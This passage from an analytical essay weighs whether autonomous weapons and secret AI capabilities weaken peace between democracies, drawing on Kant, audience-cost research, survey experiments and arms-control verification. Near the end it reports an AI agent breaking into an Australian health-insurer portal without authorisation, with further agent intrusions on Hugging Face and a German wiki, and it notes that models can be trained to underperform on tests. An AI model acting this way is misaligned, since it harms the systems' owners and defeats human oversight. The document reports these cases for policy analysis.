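The dispute over Greenland went further, because the United States left open the use of force against an ally. Greenland is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, which helped found NATO. In January 2025, shortly before he returned to office, Donald Trump declined to rule out military or economic pressure to acquire the island. A year later, several European countries sent small groups of soldiers there, and Trump announced tariffs on Denmark and seven other countries that would last until they accepted a sale. The tariffs were to start at 10 per cent in February 2026 and rise to 25 per cent in June. On 21 January, four days after announcing them, he said he would not use force. Later that day he dropped the tariffs, citing the outline of a deal he had discussed with NATO's secretary general.

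The final deal took until September. According to The Irish Times' *Trump once vowed to ‘own’ Greenland. He settled for something far less* (2026), diplomats spent months on its wording and waited for the right moment to show it to Trump. *Greenland approves security deal with Denmark and U.S. following months of Trump pressure* (Brooks, Dazio and Manenkov, 2026) reports that the deal allows more American bases, keeps the island under Danish control, and would still apply if Greenland became independent. Greenland's parliament approved it on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, and Denmark's was due to debate it later that month. Trump gained less than he had demanded, and he could perhaps have had most of what he gained by asking, since a 1951 defence agreement already gave American forces wide access.

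Why he backed down in January is less clear. Members of Congress from both parties objected, and some flew to Copenhagen, but he backed down before Congress had voted to stop him. In February the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of his tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling limited his means of pressure, but it came too late to explain his decision. Polls found very little American support for taking the island by force. This fits the survey experiments that Chiba and Gartzke describe, in which people in democracies are reluctant to attack other democracies.

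But public opposition had existed for a year without ending the threats. In the four days between the tariff announcement and the retreat, American share prices fell sharply and the European Union prepared tariffs of its own. The timing points to economic costs more than to voters or Congress, and it fits Gartzke's theory of investors and financial ties fairly well. Democratic institutions may still have mattered in the background, because a president who expects elections has reason to worry about share prices, and because those institutions made an invasion harder to imagine. How much an invasion would have harmed the president can't be measured, since he never attempted one.

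Later datasets may not record the episode. Coders will have to decide whether refusing to rule out force counts as an open threat, and a study that used Polity's current score for the United States would exclude the case whatever they decide.

### How far the record carries over

The evidence comes overwhelmingly from the years after 1945, because more democracies make many more pairs. Ten democracies make 45 pairs, while the 87 that V-Dem counts for 2025 make 3,741, so one year now adds as many observations as about eighty years did when there were ten democracies. The figure of 47 comes entirely from the postwar decades. In those decades, nuclear weapons made war between major powers far more dangerous (only the United States had them for the first four years), and American alliances covered most of the rich democracies.

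Most of the 3,741 pairs are also weak evidence of restraint, because countries such as Uruguay and Botswana have no quarrel and no means of attacking each other. A pair tests restraint only if both states are militarily capable, have a serious dispute, and share neither an alliance nor a protector. Neutral democracies such as Sweden and Ireland offer some reassurance, since they were at peace with neighbouring NATO members for decades, but they weren't competing with those neighbours for military power.

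The closest recent case of rivalry between unallied countries with elected governments is India and Pakistan. In 1999, when both had nuclear weapons, they fought for about two months around Kargil in Kashmir, and the Correlates of War project counts the conflict as a war. Pakistan's army planned the operation, and accounts differ on how much the prime minister knew. If a democracy must control its armed forces in practice, Pakistan was not a democracy, and the case is not an exception to the democratic peace. It is still a warning about elected governments whose generals control powerful weapons.

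The record is most useful for pairs such as Britain and the United States, while they remain allies. It gives good reason to expect that they will not go to war, but much weaker reason to expect that neither will put pressure on the other. It is less useful for India and the United States, which have no alliance. If the American alliances broke up, Germany and the United States would be in the same position as Britain and France in 1898, and the decades since 1945 provide hardly any evidence about that situation.

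## Voters' control over war when machines do the fighting

Where the historical record gives little guidance, a forecast has to rest on why democracies hold back from war. The oldest proposed reason is Kant's argument that citizens whose consent is needed for a war will hesitate to give it, because they would suffer the war's hardships themselves. Autonomous weapons could weaken this restraint by letting a country go to war while putting few of its citizens at risk.

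### Kant's premises

Kant argued that leaders under representative government will avoid wars that citizens would find too great a burden, because citizens bear the burden of war and leaders need their consent to wage it. Autonomous weapons reduce the burden on citizens but don't change leaders' need for their consent.

*Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost* (2022) describes a line of theory in which leaders want to fight when citizens do not, because leaders escape the physical harm of fighting or expect an outsized share of the rewards. Punishment at home narrows this gap by giving leaders a reason to avoid belligerence. Machines could also narrow it, but by making citizens more willing to go to war. Citizens whose sons and daughters stay at home are in much the same position as Kant's monarch, who could go to war without giving up his banquets.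 Elections would still make leaders follow citizens' wishes, but citizens would have less reason to be cautious.

People accept heavy losses when they think national survival is at stake, but turn against a "war of choice", such as a humanitarian intervention, once deaths seem to achieve nothing, according to research reviewed in *Killer drones* (Sauer and Schörnig, 2012). A democracy that attacked another would usually be fighting a war of choice, so its voters' fear of casualties would be a real obstacle that machines could remove.

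### Why unmanned weapons appeal to democracies

Sauer and Schörnig argue that drones make war easier, and that the interests and norms usually credited with making democracies peaceful also make unmanned weapons attractive to them. Democratic governments want to limit military spending in peacetime, keep their soldiers alive and respect the laws of war. Drones seem to help with all three. They need no life-support systems or fighter pilots, they carry no crew who could be killed, and they can circle a target for hours until fewer civilians are nearby.

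They also question the usual reading of Kant. He wrote that citizens would be "very cautious" about war, which implies that they weigh the harm against the benefits. Citizens might therefore consent to a war that looks just and seems to require little sacrifice.

During the 2011 bombing of Libya, the low risk to American forces weakened a legal check on war as well as a political one. The War Powers Resolution, an American law of 1973, generally requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. The Obama administration argued that it needed no authorisation, partly because it had no ground troops in Libya and its forces ran little risk of casualties. On that reasoning, a war fought by machines might never count as hostilities, however many people it killed on the other side. But manned aircraft also flew in the campaign, and Libya was a dictatorship,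 so the case shows a lower threshold for using force in general rather than for using it against democracies.

There is some evidence that officials think about casualties this way. Bennett (2024), in *Changing the Calculus of War*, used documents and surveys to study why Britain, Israel and Australia develop and use remote and autonomous weapons. He concluded that aversion to casualties explained the choice in Britain and Israel, while Australian elites were probably more interested in strategic advantage.

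Using machines to fight may save less than it appears to. Sauer and Schörnig cite a report that a single Predator or Reaper drone needed as many as 170 people to launch, control and repair it and to handle its images. They also warn that rivals copy the technology, and that enemies who cannot reach soldiers may attack civilians instead. Autonomous weapons also may not reduce the other burdens of war that Kant listed, such as repairs and debt.

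Casualties fall most when only one side has the machines. Both armies in Ukraine have used enormous numbers of drones, and both have lost soldiers on a scale Europe had not seen for decades. Two advanced democracies could strike each other's cities and power stations as well as drones, so their voters would still have much to fear, though voters in a strong democracy facing a weak one would have much less.

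### Does fear of costs explain the peace?

The main reply to Sauer and Schörnig is the familiar objection to Kant that citizens who fear the burdens of war should fear them whoever the enemy is. Democracies have often fought autocracies, and not always in self-defence, so something else must explain why they treat each other differently. That cause would remain even if machines removed the burdens of war.

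A defender of Kant could answer that the burdens of war have a different effect when both sides feel them. Two cautious governments, each aware that the other is cautious, have time to settle, whereas an autocrat may attack a democracy that would rather not fight. But this does not explain the wars that democracies chose to start, such as the colonial wars Doyle listed. The defender could then say that democracies expected to lose little in those wars, and that they avoid attacking each other because they tend to be rich, well armed and dangerous to attack. That version is harder to refute from history alone, because wealth, strength and democracy so often go together.

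Even if the reply is right about what makes democratic pairs different, removing the human losses from war could still make democracies more likely to fight each other. Suppose a serious dispute leads to war when voters accept both the other country as a target and the expected losses. They always accept an autocracy as a target, accept a democracy one time in ten, and accept the losses one time in ten whatever the target. If the two judgements are independent, one in ten disputes with an autocracy leads to war, and one in a hundred with a democracy. If machines then remove the losses, every dispute with an autocracy leads to war, and so does one in ten with a democracy. A dispute between democracies is still a tenth as likely to lead to war as a dispute with an autocracy, but ten times as likely as it was before.

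These numbers are invented, and real decisions are not two independent draws. But they show that the reply supports only the claim that democracies fight each other less often than other pairs of states do, not the claim that war between democracies is rare. The costs of war could help keep it rare by acting as a second barrier when voters stop seeing another democracy as an unacceptable target.

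### Experiments on attacking a democracy

Survey experiments can separate the effect of democracy from the effects of wealth and strength, because the researcher decides what respondents read about the other country. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013), about 760 adults in Britain and 1,270 in the United States read about a country that was close to building nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not, and all said whether they would support military strikes against it. In Britain, about 34 per cent supported striking the autocracy and 21 per cent supported striking the democracy. In the United States, about 53 per cent supported striking the autocracy and 42 per cent the democracy.

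Tomz and Weeks also asked what respondents expected to happen. Describing the country as a democracy reduced support for an attack mainly by making the country seem less threatening and an attack on it seem less moral. It did little to change how much respondents expected an attack to hurt their own country or how likely they thought it was to succeed. This counts against the idea that voters spare democracies because they are harder to fight, and it suggests that cheaper weapons would leave much of the gap intact. The scenario was already fairly close to remote warfare, since it described strikes rather than an invasion.

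The evidence that the label worked is stronger than the evidence on how it worked, because Tomz and Weeks randomly assigned the other country's regime type but not respondents' feelings of threat or moral unease. People who feel less threatened may also differ in other ways, and any estimate of how much of the effect passes through each feeling assumes that these differences don't distort it.

The levels of support are less reassuring than the gap, since about two in five Americans would have supported a strike on a democracy that had not attacked them. AI could also change perceived threat. If people feel less threatened by a democracy because they assume it has no hostile plans, its secret work on powerful AI could undo some of that reassurance even if its institutions stayed the same.

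In *Separate but Unequal*, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy proposed a different explanation of the experiments. They argued that the word "democracy" leads respondents to picture a mostly white country, and that race then explains their reluctance to attack it. If so, the result would be a poor guide to how Americans would treat India or Brazil. In *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, Tomz and Weeks (2025) reanalysed the evidence. In an earlier survey, people had described the imagined country in writing. Among hundreds of answers, none mentioned skin colour, and fewer than one in twenty used a word such as "Western" or "Middle Eastern" that might imply race or ethnicity. The experiments in *Separate but Unequal* also found that respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country, and that the effect of democracy remained when the description stated the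 country's racial make-up. This evidence favours Tomz and Weeks, at least for American respondents.

The effect also appears in other countries. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* reports a repeat of the study with about 3,000 people each in Brazil and Germany. In both, describing the target country as a democracy clearly reduced support for force. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* found the same reluctance to attack democracies among people in China. If citizens of an autocracy share this attitude, the difference must be that citizens of democracies have the power to make leaders act on it.

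### From voters to leaders

Survey answers cannot show whether citizens have control over war. Respondents read a few sentences about an imaginary country, and no politician was trying to persuade them. A president can describe a rival democracy as corrupt or dangerous, choose when to reveal a crisis, or act before the public has formed an opinion. In the Greenland dispute, public opposition did not prevent a year of threats.

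Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, studied people closer to the decision to use force by running an experiment on members of the Israeli parliament. They described a crisis and randomly varied whether the public favoured using force. The parliamentarians were more willing to use it when the public was in favour, and they expected serious political damage if they ignored public opinion. The result supports Kant's second premise, although the crisis was imagined and most members of a parliament never order an attack.

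Voters' control over their leaders can make war more likely. If voters stop worrying about casualties, a responsive government may use force more readily than an unresponsive one would. Strengthening that control would then not make up for voters' weaker objections to war.

### Threats made with machines

Voters also influence crises by punishing leaders who back down. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* that this punishment, which he called audience costs, makes public threats believable. Every government has a reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight, so rivals discount private threats. Public threats are riskier to make, so leaders who are bluffing have more reason to avoid them, and a rival can learn something when a leader makes one. Fearon suggested that democracies have higher audience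 costs and can therefore signal their intentions more clearly. If so, two democracies would be more likely to learn whether the other is willing to fight before a war starts.

Audience costs alone do not make a threat believable. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out that it also matters how much fighting would hurt a leader politically compared with backing down. An earlier experiment by Tomz had shown that people punish a leader who backs down, but it did not show whether they would punish a leader more for going to war.

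By lowering the political cost of fighting, machines might turn a leader's bluff into a threat the leader would carry out. Let *g* be what the leader expects to gain by fighting, *c* the political cost of fighting and *a* the audience cost of backing down. The leader carries out the threat if *g* − *c* is greater than −*a*, which means *c* is less than *g* + *a*. If *g* is 2, *a* is 3 and *c* is 6, the threat is a bluff, because *c* is greater than *g* + *a*, which is 5. If machines reduce *c* to 4, the leader would carry out the threat. If they reduce *c* to 1, the leader would carry it out even if nobody at home minded a retreat.

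When machines do the fighting, threats become more believable, but their credibility depends less on audience costs. A dictator with the same machines could threaten just as convincingly as a democracy. Whatever advantage democracies had in showing their resolve would shrink, along with any part of the democratic peace that depends on it.

Audience costs may also fall when machines replace soldiers. Governments have long sent soldiers to a border to show commitment, because the soldiers' deaths would make it very hard to stay out of a war. Losing a machine puts less pressure on a government to fight. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the deaths it might cause would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In the example above, a threat made with *c* at 4 would become a bluff again if *a*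 fell from 3 to 1. Backing down would be easier, which is good in a crisis neither side wants, but a rival would have more reason to doubt the next threat.

*Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* argues that the effect depends on the balance of power. A strong state can credibly threaten a weak one with autonomous weapons because it loses so little by using them, and it no longer needs to put troops at risk to show that it is serious. Autonomous weapons change little between states that can badly damage each other. War would still be terrible for both, so a credible threat still requires a government to put something valuable at risk, including soldiers and civilians.

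This argument seems right, and it is worrying because most pairs of democracies are militarily unequal. Suppose Norvia has a large autonomous force and Estmark has almost none. Norvia's government could threaten to seize a disputed island with little fear of losing soldiers or appearing to bluff. Estmark would probably concede. No war would occur, so the case would not count as an exception to the democratic peace, but Norvia would have made a threat that its own voters might once have considered too dangerous.

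### When audience costs sustain a conflict

Even without machines, audience costs do not obviously favour peace. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to measure these costs from how states behaved, instead of assuming that democracies have higher ones. In their model, two countries choose every month between peaceful, threatening and warlike actions, and a country incurs its audience cost if it backs down while its opponent keeps up the dispute. They fitted the model to monthly data on disputes from 1993 to 2007 to find the audience costs that best explained how states acted. The data covered 125 countries, according to Velasco (2018) in *Democracies more prone to start wars*.

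Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then asked what would happen if one country's audience costs rose. They counted each pair of countries twice, once from each side, and found that the country would start more disputes in 81 per cent of cases. It would stand firm more often in 78 per cent, because it knew it could not easily retreat, and its opponent would give way more often in 75 per cent. Higher audience costs therefore made a country more aggressive, because they made aggression more likely to succeed.

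The result changes when both countries have higher audience costs. In 80 per cent of pairs, raising both countries' costs by the same amount made peace more likely in the long run, because neither wanted to start a dispute with an opponent that would not yield. But higher costs also made a dispute harder to end once it had begun. Gibilisco told Velasco that in the model "peace and conflict are both self-enforcing". Audience costs are therefore a reason to expect fewer disputes between two democracies, but also to worry more about each one that starts.

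Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found that pairs of democracies were less inclined to go to war but not less inclined to enter crises, which fits the near-wars and threats in the historical record. They also found that voters punish leaders less for backing down when the country has a long-standing rival. A democracy with a rival had roughly the same audience costs as an autocracy with legal rules for removing its leader, such as China in the years they studied. If two democracies began to see each other as rivals in AI, they might lose much of the extra credibility that Fearon expected elections to give them.

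These figures depend on a model that holds each country's audience costs fixed throughout a dispute, and the data end before any state fought mainly with machines. The model separates the cost of taking hostile action from the cost of backing down. Autonomous weapons would directly lower the cost of hostile action, while their effect on the cost of backing down would depend on how voters feel about losing machines.

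### Public opinion on autonomous weapons

Voters might still restrain their governments if they objected to the weapons themselves. In an older Ipsos poll of 18,795 people, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 61 per cent opposed using these weapons and 22 per cent supported it. Opposition was 54 per cent in Britain and 52 per cent in the United States, but Israelis were evenly divided and half of Indian respondents were in favour. Democracies therefore don't share an aversion to these weapons. The question gave no context, so some respondents may have been objecting to war rather than to the weapons.

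Later experiments suggest that much of this opposition depends on how well the weapons work. *Algorithmic Aversion?* describes a survey of 999 Americans who read about a commander in a UN-mandated counterinsurgency operation choosing between a remotely controlled drone and one that selected its own targets. Most initially preferred human control, but many switched when they read that the autonomous drone was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Telling them that officers would be responsible for any deaths did not detectably raise support. Both options were drones, so the experiment measures attitudes to autonomy, not to saving soldiers' lives. Still, opposition that disappears when accuracy improves is unlikely to restrain governments for long.

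*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, extended this work to the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague publicised the findings in February 2026 in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and support for autonomous weapons was highest in China. Whether the enemy in the experiment was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

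The study did not vary whether the enemy was a democracy, so respondents' indifference between terrorists and an aggressive state is no evidence that they would be indifferent between an autocracy and a democracy. Tomz and Weeks varied regime type but not whether soldiers or machines would carry out the attack. Answering Kant's question for an age of autonomous weapons would require an experiment that varied both, with a separate group considering each of the four combinations.

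Researchers would need to look at overall support for an attack in such an experiment, as well as the gap between autocracies and democracies. Suppose using machines to fight raised American support for attacking an autocracy from 53 to 68 per cent, and for attacking a democracy from 42 to 57 per cent. The gap would still be 11 points, but a president who wanted to attack a democracy would now have majority support.

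## Secret and hard-to-measure AI capabilities

Voters can restrain a government only if they know what it is doing, and foreign governments can use the same information. Because a democracy holds elections, debates its budget and lets newspapers report on its army, other states need not assume the worst about it. This openness could still reassure them if machines replaced soldiers. Secrecy is a bigger problem, because AI capabilities are easy to hide, and hard to measure even when nobody hides them.

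### What an opposition reveals

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz developed the argument in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998). An opposition party wants to win the next election and often knows roughly how strong the government's position is. When the government threatens another state, the opposition gains by attacking a reckless bluff but loses by attacking a popular, well-founded threat. Governments that expect such attacks bluff less, and a foreign government can learn from whether the opposition supports a threat. Schultz later applied this argument to the Fashoda crisis. Britain's Liberal opposition backed the government while the Dreyfus affair divided French politicians, so it was fairly clear that Britain was readier to fight.

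In Schultz's account, unlike Fearon's account of audience costs, the information comes from a politician who has no incentive to help the leader deceive anyone.

In *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (1999), Schultz tested whether democracy mainly makes leaders reluctant to fight or mainly reveals which of their threats are serious. Under the first explanation, threatened states should resist democracies more often, hoping the leaders will back down, while under the second they should resist less often. In disputes between 1816 and 1980, threatened states resisted democracies less often, as the second explanation predicts. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) that many disputes in such data contain no explicit threat. Using a list of demands backed by threats, they found that democracies were no more successful than other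 states. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord had already warned that openness can make a crisis worse, because a free press also reports warlike speeches.

An opposition's silence can also reassure a neighbour, but only if the opposition would have known about something alarming. Suppose Estmark thinks there is an even chance that Norvia is secretly building an AI system to disable Estmark's power grid. If the programme exists, Norvia's opposition has an 80 per cent chance of discovering it and objecting. If it doesn't exist, the opposition has a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. If the opposition stays silent, Estmark should lower its estimate from 50 per cent to 18. But if Norvia were just as democratic and its opposition had only a 20 per cent chance of discovering the programme and objecting, silence should lower the estimate only to 47 per cent.

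### Why AI is hard to see

Before 1914, Britain and Germany could follow each other's naval plans because parliaments voted money for battleships, which took years to build in well-known yards. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that its owner can copy. The same general-purpose model can write software for a ministry or, with further training and suitable tools, break into foreign networks. Even if one democracy knows that another has the model, it doesn't know how the other's intelligence service uses it.

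Testing is of limited help in measuring AI capabilities. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found weaknesses in how researchers defined and scored the abilities they claimed to measure. This is one of the reviews behind Rendall and colleagues' doubts about testing.

Governments also have a reason to keep cyber capabilities secret, because a rival that learns of a way into its network can close it. A navy can display its ships without making them less effective. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win.

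Much of the most advanced AI work takes place in private companies, which answer to parliaments only indirectly. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals may treat a company's abilities as the state's, whether or not the two work closely together. Chinese military researchers repeatedly made this link after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo system reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. The link has some basis, because the Pentagon has awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A neighbour judging American power must therefore estimate what the companies have built, what they have sold to the government and what the government could obtain from them in a crisis.

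Governments classify many military uses of AI. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, describes two obstacles to overseeing them. National security secrecy keeps the public, and often legislators and courts, from learning what a programme does. Those who do get access face a second obstacle, because even the AI system's developers may be unable to explain its reasoning.

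Deeks is mainly concerned with accountability at home, but her argument also matters for relations between democracies. Schultz's opposition politician can reveal a government's plans only if somebody in the government understands and records them. If Norvia's defence minister doesn't know how an AI system would behave in a crisis, Estmark can't find out from the minister's answers in parliament, even if they are honest.

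### Proving that a capability is absent

A single demonstration can prove that an AI system has a capability, but a system that fails every test may still have it. The testers may have used the wrong instructions or tools, or the developers may have trained the system to do badly when tested. Even under ideal conditions, if a system fails 100 independent attempts to break into a network, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its success rate is below about 3 per cent, because a system with a 3 per cent success rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of failing all 100. An intelligence service that made 1,000 attempts at that rate would expect to succeed about 30 times.

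The difficulty is greater for a whole country, because Norvia would have to show that no laboratory, company or agency had such a system anywhere. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, compares this with the negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each side needed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

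Daley thinks the computing power used to train models is the easiest thing to monitor. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and an agreement could require operators to hand over records. Specialised chips might use cryptography to confirm how a company had used them without revealing its training methods. He imagines the United States and China telling each other about every training run above a certain size, so that neither is taken by surprise.

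Through monitoring of this kind, Estmark could learn that Norvia was training a powerful model. It would learn much less about what Norvia did with the model afterwards, and it could miss a smaller programme that adapted an existing model for cyber attacks. If both democracies have large AI companies, the existence of powerful models will often be public anyway, so the harder problem is detecting their secret uses.

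### The inspection trade-off

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states seldom limit their weapons because the inspections needed to show that each side is complying may also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war. If one state needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they will not agree, even when both would be better off with fewer weapons.

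A country that admits inspectors risks being spied on. In 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UN inspections for banned weapons in Iraq during the 1990s to listen to the communications of Saddam Hussein's security forces. American and British aircraft had bombed some of those forces' bases a few weeks before the reports.

How much inspection a state needs depends on what the other could gain by cheating. Let *p* be the chance that Estmark catches a hidden Norvian system, *G* what Norvia gains if it isn't caught, and *L* what it loses if it is. Cheating pays if (1 − *p*)*G* exceeds *pL*, so Estmark can deter it only if *p* is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough. If the gain is nine times the loss, Estmark needs 90 per cent. A secret system that could disable a country's defences might well offer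 a gain that large, and Norvia would have to open up much more of its programme to give Estmark a 90 per cent chance of detecting it.

AI also makes each inspection more revealing. An inspector could leave with a copy of a model, which is not possible with a missile. Even limited access could show how to fool the system or which foreign networks it was trained to attack. Daley adds that better AI analysis would help inspectors detect violations but also work out other secrets from the same records. Cryptographic checks could ease this trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets, but only for facts the chips were designed to confirm.

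Friendly democracies may have less to fear from revealing secrets to each other, because they think they are unlikely ever to fight. Britain and the United States already share intelligence that neither would show China. But this helps most where states already trust each other. Norvia and Estmark need inspection because each doubts the other's intentions, and they would have the same doubts about the inspectors.

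### Whether democracy makes verification easier

Democracy could reduce the need for foreign inspectors if people inside the country reveal what its government hides. Whistleblowers have done this for military AI. In 2018 the press revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven to analyse drone footage. Thousands of Google employees protested, and the company decided not to renew the contract. The employees could organise openly because much of the company's work was unclassified. But an employee with a security clearance who reveals classified material risks prison, as Edward Snowden did when he disclosed American surveillance programmes in 2013.

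Companies can also try to keep their staff quiet. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not confirm that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki site until after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not address whether executives did. The press uncovered this incident, but it was a civilian one that had left traces on a public website.

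AI may also reduce the number of people who know enough to blow the whistle. If 200 people work on a secret programme and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent. If AI agents do most of the work and only ten people remain, that chance falls to about 10 per cent.

Legislative oversight is more reliable in one respect, because some legislators have a legal right to see classified material. But foreign governments may learn nothing from it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the head of American intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not knowingly. Wyden knew this was untrue, but secrecy rules stopped him from saying so, and the public found out in June from Snowden.

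Michael Colaresi argues in *Democracy Declassified* (2014) that oversight can work after a delay. If legislators, courts and journalists can eventually expose abuses, officials have a reason to behave while the secret lasts. This is a good defence of secrecy within a democracy, but it is less reassuring to neighbouring countries, because an AI system that could do serious harm within hours might have done it years before anyone opened the files.

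Public politics can make inspection agreements harder to reach. Daley notes that domestic opponents can use any remaining doubt to demand more assurance than the other side will give. The political opposition that Schultz describes, which helps a foreign government judge whether a threat is serious, would have the same incentive to attack a treaty as too weak.

Suppose insiders have an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a hidden Norvian system. If Estmark needs a 50 per cent chance of detection, it needs no inspectors. If it needs 90 per cent, inspectors must have an 80 per cent chance of finding the system themselves, so that the chance of both groups missing it is only 10 per cent (0.5 × 0.2). Democracy would therefore help considerably with modest AI programmes, but much less with the most important ones, which need a higher chance of detection.

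### Covert action between democracies

Democracies have sometimes acted against other elected governments when they expected to keep it secret. In *Overt Peace, Covert War?* (2010), Alexander Downes and Mary Lauren Lilley used the American campaign against Salvador Allende to test explanations of the democratic peace. Allende won the most votes in Chile's presidential election in September 1970. Within two weeks President Nixon had ordered the CIA to stop him taking office, and officials kept part of the operation secret from the State Department and the American ambassador. The CIA then spent about $8 million working against Allende and supporting his opponents before the Chilean army overthrew him in 1973.

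Downes and Lilley concluded that neither shared democratic norms nor democratic institutions restrained the Nixon administration. American officials knew that Chileans had elected Allende, but did not treat his government as trustworthy. Congress and the voters could have objected only if they had known about the covert action against him. A Senate committee published its account of that action in 1975, two years after the coup, so the delayed oversight Colaresi describes did work, but too late to help Allende.

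In *Stasis or Decay?* (2015), Michael Poznansky offered a way to reconcile Chile with the democratic peace, arguing that leaders judge where another democracy is heading as well as what it is now. They may act covertly against an elected government if they expect it to end democracy, but they hold back if they expect it to stay democratic. American officials did fear that Allende would turn Chile into a communist dictatorship.

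This explains why the United States treated Chile differently from Denmark, but it weakens the restraint considerably. Nobody can check a prediction about another country's institutions when it is made, and officials who already want to intervene have an incentive to make a pessimistic one. Chilean democracy did end, but the generals ended it. A government that feared a democratic rival's lead in AI could make a similar prediction about that rival.

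The United States also intervened in elections outside Chile. Dov Levin counted 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to help one side in foreign elections between 1946 and 2000, 81 of them by the United States. Most were secret. He included only competitive elections, so many of the countries were democracies by at least a loose definition. Paying a party's campaign costs is much less serious than organising a coup, but it still shows little respect for another country's voters.

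Cyber operations are harder to study because the victim may never identify the attacker. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found cyber conflict in only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011. This suggests restraint, or at least little visible activity, but the study covered only rivals, so it left out friendly democracies. Any comparison of regime types also depends on who gets caught and who publishes the evidence. When the American security firm Symantec described a sophisticated spying program called Regin in 2014, it did not name the country responsible.

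Documents leaked by Edward Snowden attributed a break-in at Belgacom, Belgium's main telecommunications company, to British intelligence, and journalists linked the break-in to the Regin malware. Other documents indicated that the United States had targeted the phone of Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel. Democracies therefore do break into each other's networks, including those of close allies. These cases involved spying, and there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of one established democracy secretly sabotaging another's essential networks. Public evidence doesn't show how much of this is due to restraint rather than successful secrecy.

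### An AI agent in an Australian government portal

A recent, apparently unintended case shows how long an AI intrusion from one democracy into another can go unnoticed. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from official emails and messages. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to send commands to the portal's server without a password and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

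Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the review followed the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an American technology firm. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for tips from the public. Staff found the message the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI's email.

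OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach, then at least 29 more to tell anyone in the Australian government. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office, roughly 92 days after the breach. The last delay is a warning about relying on openness, since a government can receive a message without its leaders knowing about it.

Once the government announced the breach in late September, democratic institutions worked fairly well. The government began a rapid review, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* asked whether existing laws, reporting duties and penalties were adequate. On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. He apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government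 hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said that staff had seen a technical problem and so had contacted technical staff instead of ministers. In November, after a senator's request, the government released almost 100 pages of correspondence, which showed that both it and OpenAI had delayed.

OpenAI probably committed no offence under current Australian law, and the federal police opened no case because nobody had made a formal complaint, according to Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026), which draws on Australian press reports. In The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell the government. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry had no clear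 standard for reporting such behaviour. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and promised a regulator and a bill in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review recommended that officials consider reporting deadlines, but this does not yet create a duty to report.

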